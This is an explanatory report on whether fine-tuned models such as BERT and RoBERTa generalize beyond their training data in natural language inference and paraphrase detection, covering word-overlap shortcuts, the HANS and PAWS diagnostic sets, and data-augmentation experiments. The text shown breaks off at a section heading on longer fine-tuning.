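# Whether fine-tuned language models extrapolate to patterns absent from their training data

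## The question and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning means further training a general language model on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuned models often score well on new examples of the same kind. Researchers disagree about whether they can also handle kinds of input absent from the labelled examples.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two sentences, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". They use the same words, but the first does not imply the second. A model that had learned the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words would wrongly infer the second from the first, because the rule ignores word order.

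The same rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", a pair from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). Every word of the second sentence again occurs in the first, and this time the first sentence does imply the second. A correct answer on this pair is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out who paid whom.

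### The task, the data and the models

Both pairs are examples of natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if it makes the hypothesis false, and *neutral* if it does neither. Strictly, the doctor and lawyer pair is *neutral*, although a reader who takes the premise to hint at a one-way visit could argue for *contradiction*. Because it is often unclear which of these two labels fits such pairs, McCoy and colleagues merged them into one, *non-entailment*, and most later studies of the same problem have done the same.

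Most of the models discussed here learned the task from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its training set has 392,702 pairs. The premises come from existing texts in five genres: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three hypotheses, one for each label: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The labels are therefore about equally frequent, and a model that always gives the same answer gets little more than a third of the pairs right.

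The models are mostly BERT and RoBERTa. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the Google model's training in two stages. Pre-training needs no labels. The model reads books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all, with some words hidden, and learns to predict the hidden words from the text on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights. The researchers add a small output layer for the new task, feed in the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and adjust all the weights, including those in the new layer, on the labelled pairs. The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters and the large version has 340 million.

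RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but changes the pre-training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained the model for longer, in larger batches, and on more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. They also dropped the task of recognising the next passage. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of what pre-training contributes. On held-out MNLI pairs, the base version of BERT reached 84.5%, the same network fine-tuned from random weights reached 67.9%, and the large version of RoBERTa reached 89.1%. Both models are old and much smaller than current language models, but they supply most of the evidence on this question. Most of that evidence also comes from NLI, and results on MNLI alone are not enough to support a conclusion about fine-tuned models in general.

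*Standard fine-tuning* means fine-tuning with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and with equal weight on every example. For N training pairs the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a premise with its hypothesis, yᵢ is the correct label, and p is the probability that the model gives to that label. A pair on which the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum. A pair on which it gives the correct label only 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the average over all pairs, and this average is where the trouble with rare examples begins.

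### Word overlap as a shortcut

*Word overlap* is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write it as

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|,

with h for the words of the hypothesis and p for those of the premise. "The lawyer visited the doctor" has five words, all five occur in "The doctor visited the lawyer", and the overlap is 5/5 = 1. One of their own examples has the premise "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" and a hypothesis that differs only in having "women" for "men". Eleven of its twelve words recur, so the overlap is 11/12, or 0.917, and the label is non-entailment. The length of the premise does not enter the denominator, so a short hypothesis cut out of a very long premise still has an overlap of 1.

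The table shows the formula applied to four pairs from the MNLI training set. The first three appear as McCoy, Min and Linzen print them, and the last comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | entailment | 4/4 = 1 |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | contradiction | 3/5 = 0.6 |
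| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | neutral | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| A subcategory of accuracy is consistency. | Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency. | non-entailment | 6/6 = 1 |

On the first three pairs, a model could tell whether the label is entailment by checking whether the overlap is complete. That check is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right label on most training examples but is not valid in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions, and they regard many separate failures of deep learning as cases of this one problem. Other papers use "heuristics", "biases" or "spurious correlations" to mean much the same thing. NLI has other shortcuts besides word overlap. For instance, the word "not" occurs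 often in contradictions, so a model can learn to answer *contradiction* wherever it appears. Shortcuts also occur in vision. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite a network that recognised monkeys well but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures appeared with people.

The pair about accuracy and consistency is a *counterexample*, a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Several papers call these minority examples. For the word-overlap shortcut, Tu and colleagues count 727 in the MNLI training set, or 0.19% of it. These are non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If a model assigned a probability of only 0.01 to the correct label for each of the 727 pairs, they would together add less than 0.01 to the average loss. McCoy and colleagues make the general point that when a heuristic usually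 gives the right output, learning more than the heuristic does little to reduce the loss.

Ordinary evaluation also can't show whether a model relies on word overlap. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. For MNLI, researchers usually measure it on a development set of 9,815 pairs from the five training genres. If counterexamples are as rare there as in training, the set contains about 18 of them. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples, and accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. That 1.2-point spread is about six times what a model would lose by getting all 18 counterexamples wrong.

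MNLI also has a "mismatched" test set, with premises from five genres that do not occur in training, such as letters and face-to-face conversations. Even this set may not test unfamiliar patterns. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses to the same kind of instructions, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen conjecture that counterexamples are scarce because of this way of collecting data, not because of any one genre. If they are right, a shortcut that works on travel guides will work on letters too. In tests by Devlin and colleagues, the large version of BERT scored 86.7% on the familiar genres and 85.9% on the new ones. The small gap fits the conjecture, but a model that had learned inference would show it too.

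*Debiasing* is any change to the data, the loss or the training schedule meant to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. For example, a researcher may add counterexamples to the training set or give less weight to pairs that a model can solve using the shortcut. Standard fine-tuning is the usual baseline for these methods.

### Common, rare and absent patterns

A good score on pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer can mean different things, depending on the model's training data.

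The common pattern in the training data is complete overlap with the label *entailment*, though it is common only in comparison with complete overlap without that label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen count 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that go against it. Tu and colleagues count 727 that go against it, presumably because the two groups match words differently. A model gets the common pattern right whether it uses the shortcut or reads the sentences properly, so success on it doesn't show which the model is doing.

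A pattern may also be present but rare, as complete overlap without entailment is in the full MNLI training set. A model that gets the doctor and lawyer example right after training on this set may have learned to do so from the pair about accuracy and consistency and a few hundred others like it. That would be an achievement, because more examples support the overlap shortcut than contradict it, but the model has seen labelled evidence that the shortcut fails. Some of that evidence is weak, because 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation and still apply the overlap shortcut everywhere else.

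Finally, a pattern may be absent. Suppose a researcher deletes every pair with complete overlap and the label *non-entailment*, then fine-tunes a model on the rest. The overlap rule and the correct rule now give the same answer on every remaining pair with complete overlap, so the loss on those pairs does not favour either rule. If the model still labels the doctor and lawyer example correctly, something other than direct labelled evidence must have led it to the correct rule, perhaps the design of the network, what the model learned in pre-training, or the way the researcher fine-tuned it. A preference among rules that fit the training data equally well is usually called an *inductive bias*. In this report, *extrapolation* means success on an absent pattern and excludes learning from a few examples.

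"Absent" here means absent from the labelled data. BERT's pre-training text contains millions of sentences with subjects and objects, so the model may well represent the difference between visiting and being visited. But in the case just described, no labelled example shows that this difference matters for entailment.

Whether a pattern is absent from the training data also depends on how narrowly one describes it. MNLI contains pairs with complete word overlap and no entailment, so under that description the doctor and lawyer example belongs to a rare pattern. Under a narrower description, such as pairs that swap the subject and object of an ordinary verb, the training set might contain very few examples or none. Two researchers who describe the pattern differently can therefore disagree about whether a model has extrapolated, even if they agree on how many examples of each kind the training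 set contains.

### The disagreement

Tu and colleagues concluded that pre-trained models under standard fine-tuning learn from rare counterexamples and do not extrapolate to patterns absent from the training data. Rajaee and colleagues removed counterexamples from the data that one debiasing method uses, and the method kept nearly all of its gains on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with complete word overlap. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns standard fine-tuning and the second a debiasing method. But the second does not fit the explanation of debiasing that the first suggests, which is that debiasing helps models learn more from counterexamples. Rajaee and colleagues left open how debiasing helps and how models come to handle patterns they did not see in training.

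There are four main views on this question. The coverage view is that a fine-tuned model handles a pattern only if the labelled data include at least some examples of it. A second view is that pre-training determines which of several equally well-fitting rules a model applies to new inputs. A third, more hopeful about debiasing, is that a change in training can lead a model to a rule that is also right on absent patterns. The sceptical view is that debiasing mostly makes a model less likely to answer *entailment*, so that it makes fewer errors on non-entailment pairs and more on entailment pairs, without getting better at judging what follows from what.

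## How HANS and PAWS test for shortcuts

Held-out MNLI pairs include too few counterexamples to show whether a model relies on word overlap, so researchers use *diagnostic sets*, tests designed so that a model using a particular shortcut must fail on a known part of them. Tu and colleagues used HANS for natural language inference and PAWS for recognising paraphrases. Most of the evidence in the disagreement comes from HANS.

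### Three nested shortcuts

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three shortcuts. *Lexical overlap* is the word-overlap rule already described. *Subsequence* is the rule that a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words. *Constituent* is the rule that a premise entails any complete branch of its parse tree, such as a whole clause. Each rule is right on some pairs and wrong on others:

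| Shortcut | Succeeds on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

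The constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut, which is a special case of lexical overlap. "The actor slept" is a complete clause of the sentence beginning with "if", so it is also an unbroken run of words from the premise, and all three shortcuts give the wrong answer on that pair. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it is not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". Only the two broader shortcuts apply to it. McCoy and colleagues kept the groups separate by ensuring that no lexical overlap pair also fell under a narrower shortcut, and that no subsequence pair had a constituent as its hypothesis.

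HANS tests three rules, chosen with different kinds of network in mind. A model that ignores word order might adopt the lexical overlap rule, one that reads from left to right might adopt the subsequence rule, and one that works from a parse tree might adopt the constituent rule.

### Construction and scoring

Each shortcut has ten subcases, five in which *entailment* is the correct answer and five in which it is wrong. McCoy and colleagues wrote a template for each subcase and generated 1,000 pairs from it, which makes 10,000 pairs per shortcut and 30,000 in all. One subsequence template is

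The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Later sections call the 15,000 pairs labelled *entailment* HANS+ and the 15,000 labelled *non-entailment* HANS−. Word overlap is 1 in every pair, so a model cannot use it to tell the two halves apart.

Filling templates with random words could introduce new shortcuts. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis were "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore took their core vocabulary from an earlier study in which every noun could sensibly be the subject or object of every verb, and checked their own additions by hand.

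A second control ensures that the training data contains each verb in the relevant constructions. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that had seen "believed" only with a noun as its object might misread the premise for that reason alone. For such templates, HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. This makes unfamiliar grammar a less likely explanation for a failure. The model has seen "believed" followed by a clause many times, though perhaps never with a label that shows what such a sentence entails.

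McCoy and colleagues scored models trained on MNLI's three labels by taking the most probable label, then treating *neutral* and *contradiction* as the same label. Adding those two labels' probabilities before choosing, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

Because the halves are equal in size, overall accuracy on HANS is the average of the accuracies on each half:

A = ½ (A₊ + A₋).

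A model that always answers *entailment* has A₊ = 1 and A₋ = 0, so it scores 50% overall. The same is true of any model that answers *entailment* with a fixed probability q whatever the pair, because A₊ = q and A₋ = 1 − q average to ½. Lowering q from 1 to 0.4 raises accuracy on HANS− from 0% to 60% without making the model any better at telling the two halves apart. A high score on HANS− is therefore weak evidence without the score on HANS+. The overall score is also not enough by itself, because 60% could mean 100% on HANS+ and 20% on HANS−, or 60% on each.

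### The results of 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences without using word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree. Only BERT had large-scale pre-training. The table gives accuracy on the MNLI test set and on the six parts of HANS.

| Model | MNLI | HANS+ (overlap / subsequence / constituent) | HANS− (overlap / subsequence / constituent) |
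|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

All four models were close to perfect where the shortcuts give the right answer and far below chance where they don't. The scores on the two halves show that BERT was answering *entailment* almost every time. Its six figures average about 55%, which on its own might look like guessing.

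BERT's few successes on HANS− were uneven. It scored 0% on subject and object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" with "The artist mentioned the senators", and 0% on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with "The senators helped the managers". It scored 39% on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists". That 39% is less impressive because BERT also answered *non-entailment* on 23% of the matching HANS+ pairs, where the correct answer was *entailment*. Its 77% accuracy on those pairs was its lowest on any HANS+ subcase.

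The model did better at telling clauses under "unless" or "if" from clauses under "because", rejecting about half of the first kind and accepting all of the second. Yet it scored 0% on the main clauses of "unless" and "if" sentences, wrongly accepting, for example, that "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" entails "The doctors resigned". It may have learned how "unless" affects the words right after it but not how it affects the rest of the sentence.

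SPINN was trained on the same pairs as ESIM and Decomposable Attention but did better than either on the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS−. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some signal against the shortcuts and that a network with parse trees is better able to use it. However, the differences are small, and SPINN was the least accurate of the four models on MNLI.

These figures are outdated as a ranking of models, but the basic result still holds for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for discovering shortcuts, reports that BERT-base scores 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS after standard fine-tuning. On the lexical overlap part of HANS−, the model scores 9.5%, with a spread of almost ten points. Researchers also apply HANS to newer models. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to look for the same shortcuts in Llama-2-7B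 after fine-tuning on MNLI.

### Human accuracy

A low score on HANS would mean little if people also found the sentences impossible. McCoy and colleagues collected judgements from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and from three linguists unfamiliar with the project. The crowd workers averaged 76% and the linguists 97%. The crowd average covers 95 participants, after the researchers excluded another 105 for getting at least one of ten easy control questions wrong, such as whether a sentence entails itself. It therefore reflects fairly careful readers, who spent about nine seconds on each pair.

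In an earlier study, workers from the same site scored 92% on MNLI pairs, so HANS is harder for people than MNLI is. Some HANS sentences are easy to misread. In "The senators paid in the office danced", many readers will first take "paid" as the main verb and think the senators paid somebody. Psychologists have found that such misreadings can persist. In one experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

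Difficulty does not explain the models' results, however. The crowd workers scored 75% on entailment pairs and 77% on non-entailment pairs, so they showed no bias towards answering *entailment*. BERT averaged about 97% and 12%, respectively. The linguists' score of 97% also indicates that the labels are sound and that a careful reader can label the pairs correctly.

### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

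A model might fail on HANS because its design can't represent the difference between the two halves of the dataset, or because training on MNLI did too little to teach it that difference. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs to the MNLI training set, about 8% of its size. The new pairs came from the same thirty subcases as the test pairs, but none of the new pairs appeared in the test.

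After training on the larger set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM at least 99%, and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention scored 100% on the constituent part of HANS− but only 26% on the lexical overlap part, which a model that ignores word order cannot properly solve. BERT kept its accuracy on MNLI (84.4%, against 84.1% before), as did ESIM, while Decomposable Attention fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN from 67.0% to 63.9%. The earlier difficulty BERT and ESIM had with HANS therefore came from their training data.

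Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure. They take a model that fails a diagnostic set, train it further on a small number of examples from that set, and test it again. If it now does well on both the diagnostic set and the original test, the original training data lacked examples the model needed. If nothing changes, the weakness is in the model. If accuracy on the original test falls, the two datasets may differ systematically, for instance in how often each label occurs. One diagnostic set they examined lowers word overlap by adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Training ESIM on a hundred of these examples closed over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on the two tests.

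Models that score perfectly after training on HANS-like pairs may have learned only thirty templates and a label for each, and nothing about inference in general. McCoy and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and ran a harder test.

### Withholding some subcases

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" also ran five experiments that each added examples from twenty-four of the thirty HANS subcases to the full MNLI training set, then tested the model on the other six. Each subcase was left out once. These experiments test extrapolation only in a limited sense, because MNLI itself may have contained a few pairs like those in the omitted subcases.

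The table compares BERT trained on MNLI alone with BERT trained on MNLI and the HANS-like pairs that were not withheld. In the first five rows, the researchers withheld the HANS− and HANS+ versions together. They withheld the two kinds of passive in separate experiments.

| Withheld subcases | HANS−: MNLI alone | HANS−: with other subcases added | HANS+: MNLI alone | HANS+: with other subcases added |
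|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening adverb ("probably" / "certainly") | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clause under a verb ("said" / "remembered") | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Clause under a linking word ("unless" / "because") | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Main clause beside such a clause | 0% | 17% | 100% | 97% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

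The best evidence of transfer comes from adverbs. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors", but "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" does entail "The lawyers advised the manager". The added training pairs included neither type, yet BERT got 84% of the first type and 96% of the second right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on other subcases, such as those with "if" and "or", taught BERT not to rely on the constituent shortcut indiscriminately, so it could use what it had learned about the adverbs themselves. When trained on MNLI alone, BERT got 8% of the "probably" type right, so anything it had learned about that word had not been affecting its answers.

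BERT's accuracy on "unless" is even higher, at 100%, but it accepted only 3% of the pairs with "because", where *entailment* is correct. It labelled nearly all pairs *non-entailment* whichever linking word introduced the clause, so the 100% doesn't show that it can tell the two words apart. The results for verbs follow the same pattern, but less strongly.

With passives, transfer failed completely. When McCoy and colleagues withheld entailed passives, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy on them dropped from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained a thousand passive premises labelled *non-entailment*, and the researchers think BERT may have learned that a passive premise means *non-entailment*. When they withheld non-entailed passives but kept entailed ones, accuracy on the non-entailed passives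 stayed at 0%. In both cases, BERT gave the withheld passives the label it had seen with other passives. Conjunctions followed this pattern only when the non-entailed ones were withheld, which lowered accuracy on them from 39% to 8%. When entailed conjunctions were withheld, accuracy on them rose from 77% to 100%.

On the fifteen non-entailment subcases, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% with MNLI alone to 56% when the tested subcase was missing from the added data. On the fifteen entailment subcases, it fell from 98% to 73%. Average accuracy across all thirty rose from 55% to 64%. BERT learned something that carried over to unseen templates, but much of the gain on the non-entailment subcases came from answering *non-entailment* more often overall.

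### Transfer to other sentences

McCoy and colleagues also tested the augmented BERT on a dataset of comparisons from outside HANS, which Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) had introduced in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman" but entails an exact copy of itself. Both pairs use the same words, so a model that ignores word order can't do better than 50%. Dasgupta and colleagues had found that an earlier neural model mostly answered *entailment* for both kinds of pair, and they proposed that it had learned to treat high word overlap as a sign of entailment.

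Adding HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, even though HANS contains no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary. On long ones, which have extra adjectives and phrases attached to the nouns, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues guess that accuracy rose more on the short sentences because HANS sentences are also short. Accuracy on the entailed comparisons stayed at 100%. But if the entailed hypotheses simply repeat their premises, a model could do well on both labels with a crude rule that accepts exact copies and rejects the same words in a new order.

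*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes a later experiment that augmented BERT's training data with sentence pairs in which the subject and object were exchanged. These pairs differed from the HANS swaps in vocabulary and some details of syntax, yet BERT's accuracy on the HANS swaps reached 100%. Its accuracy on passives reached only 13% with the same augmentation. BERT had learned something about exchanging subject and object that did not depend on particular words, but it did not apply this to passive sentences, which also test who did what to whom.

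### PAWS: edited sentences in place of templates

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests a related shortcut on a different task, deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Models usually learn this task from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found that only about 1,000 of these pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model can therefore learn to treat any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases. This shortcut fails on "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have the same words but different meanings.

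The researchers used two methods to generate new sentences from real ones in QQP and Wikipedia. The first was word swapping. Software labelled each word or phrase with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation. A search then rearranged the words and phrases, putting each only in a position with the same label. A language model trained on a billion words scored the results, and the researchers kept only those that were nearly as probable as the original sentence. Only about 3% of the source sentences yielded a usable swap.

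Swapping words usually changes the meaning, and 88% of the swapped pairs from Wikipedia were not paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues also needed paraphrases with high word overlap, so they translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back into English. They chose German because it led to more reordering than the other languages they tried. They kept sentences with nearly the same words as the original, favouring those whose word order had changed. Of these pairs, 95% were paraphrases. They did not use this method on Quora questions, which their translation system handled badly.

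Annotators read each swapped sentence without seeing its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They kept about 88% of the sentences. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

At this stage a model could still have guessed the label from how a pair was made, since swapping gave mostly non-paraphrases and back-translation mostly paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore added pairs that match a swapped sentence with a back-translation of the same source. They labeled a new pair a paraphrase if both sentences had the source's meaning and a non-paraphrase if only one did. They left out pairs where neither did, because the label was unknown. The finished dataset has 108,463 pairs, of which 12,665 come from Quora.

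BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on held-out QQP pairs but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. The baseline differs from that of HANS because about 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases. If the 677 test pairs have the same mix, a model that always predicts *paraphrase* would score about 31%, close to BERT's score, and one that always predicts *not a paraphrase* would score about 69%. Adding roughly 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85.0%, well above even the 69% baseline, with no loss on QQP. The same addition raised the score of a simple model that ignores most word order only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

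Tu and colleagues compared the two diagnostic sets. HANS examples average 9.2 words and PAWS examples 20.7, counting the longer sentence of each pair, and PAWS parse trees are deeper (11.4 levels against 7.5). When the researchers fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from one set or the other, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach about 90%. HANS repeats a few sentence patterns hundreds of times each, whereas a PAWS pair usually comes from its own sentence, and the clues to whether a reordering changes the meaning differ from pair to pair. PAWS is therefore harder to pass by learning the test's format, but it gives less information about why a model fails, because its pairs are not sorted into labelled subcases like the thirty in HANS.

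### What template tests can establish

A model that scores near 100% on HANS+ and near 0% on HANS− clearly isn't applying the correct rule to these sentences. The scores are weaker evidence that it uses a particular shortcut, and McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the shortcuts. Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so a model that answered *entailment* on all short, unfamiliar sentences about doctors and lawyers would get the same scores. Separating the two explanations would require sentences in the same style with less word overlap.

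Success on these tests is even harder to interpret than failure. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that such tests can reveal that a model lacks the right rule but can't confirm that it has the rule, because no test covers all the inputs to which the rule applies. They make this point about their own method, in which experts make small edits to test examples, usually to change the correct label. They say it also holds for ordinary test sets and challenge sets, so it applies to both HANS and PAWS.

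Liu and colleagues found that ESIM needed only 100 examples to close its entire performance gap on a set of NLI problems about numbers. The model seemed unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. They then found that three simple rules were enough for over 80% accuracy on that set. The hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the set's examples, and 95% of those had the label *neutral*.

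Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, looked for the same problem by varying the training and test templates separately. One of the two patterns they studied was the rewording of "lend Italy some land" as "lend some land to Italy". BERT trained on MNLI got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right but only 2.3% of the contradictory ones, a similar imbalance to its results on HANS. Further training on up to 4,000 template pairs raised accuracy on the contradictory pairs to about 90%. The improvement carried over to verbs BERT had not seen in those pairs, but less well from simple sentences to long, deeply nested ones.

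Rozen and colleagues also tested comparisons between numbers, as in "more than 7 years" entailing "more than 2 years". BERT did well when the training and test numbers both came from the range 30 to 49. On numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, in the same sentence templates, its score stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. Testing only on numbers from 30 to 49 would have hidden this failure. Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT had mostly memorised the order of particular numbers.

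## The view that coverage in the training data sets the limit

The coverage view predicts failures like BERT's on numbers outside its training range. Tu and colleagues, who argue for this view, think pre-training helps a model learn more from the few counterexamples in its training data but doesn't enable it to extrapolate beyond them.

They fine-tuned five models on MNLI and on QQP for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version of each that did best on held-out data from the same source. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, and "PAWS" refers only to the Quora part of that dataset.

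| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base network, random starting weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, accuracy rises from chance to 77.1% as models get larger and have more pre-training. On PAWS, it barely changes, and BERT-base does worse than the same network without pre-training. Every PAWS score is also far below the roughly 69% a model would get by always answering *not a paraphrase*. If pre-training made models generally sensitive to word order, it should have helped on both tests. Tu and colleagues looked for the explanation in the training data.

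### Removing the counterexamples

Besides the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, Tu and colleagues found 247 in QQP, which are pairs of questions that use the same words but are not paraphrases. They hypothesized that pre-trained models do better on HANS because they learn more from such pairs. If so, deleting the pairs should remove the advantage.

To test this, they took the MNLI pairs labelled *neutral* or *contradiction* and sorted them by word overlap. They deleted the pairs with the most overlap, fine-tuned each model on what was left and measured its accuracy on HANS, then repeated this with larger deletions. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of training pairs at random, because a smaller training set might lower accuracy regardless of which pairs were removed.

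Randomly deleting training examples left accuracy on HANS about the same. Deleting high-overlap non-entailment pairs lowered it for every model, and larger deletions lowered it more. With 6.4% removed, most pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

The control makes it hard to attribute the loss to the amount of data. Without the relevant labelled pairs, pre-training and standard fine-tuning were not enough for most of these models to answer HANS correctly. However, the deletion removed 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs. That is some 35 times the number with complete overlap, so far more than the counterexamples was removed. The result for RoBERTa-large is also ambiguous. The model may have learned from the weaker evidence that remained, which would fit Tu and colleagues' account, or its pre-training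 may have given it some preference for the correct rule.

Tu and colleagues did not explain why pre-training would help a model learn from rare examples. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, suggest that this skill comes from pre-training. They ranked 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then compared the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The large versions had 4% and 8% lower perplexity than the base versions on probable sentences, and 15% and 33% lower on improbable ones. Large models are thus better at predicting rare kinds of sentence, and the same capacity might help them learn from rare labelled pairs. Bandel and colleagues present this link as speculation, and their comparison does not test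 it.

### Why PAWS scores barely moved

QQP also has counterexamples, so the same explanation seems to predict progress on PAWS. Tu and colleagues answer that some patterns take more examples to learn than others. Their main evidence is that learning curves rose much faster on HANS than on PAWS when models were trained directly on each set. In a typical PAWS pair, a model must distinguish "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" from the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. Within PAWS, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were less accurate on sentences that were longer and had deeper parse trees. A few hundred counterexamples may therefore be enough for the patterns in HANS but too few for those in PAWS.

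The view that coverage sets the limit is plausible, but the learning curves are only indirect evidence for it. The HANS training and test pairs came from the same templates, so a model can easily generalize from one set to the other. The counterexamples in MNLI don't follow those templates, so the curves don't show how many MNLI counterexamples a model needs to do well on HANS.

The answer also makes the coverage view harder to refute. If a model fails on a pattern that occurs in its training data, a defender can always reply that there were too few examples. To make a firm prediction, defenders would need to estimate before the test how many examples a given pattern requires. In practice, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, researchers who add counterexamples to a dataset may not know how many to add.

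### Longer fine-tuning

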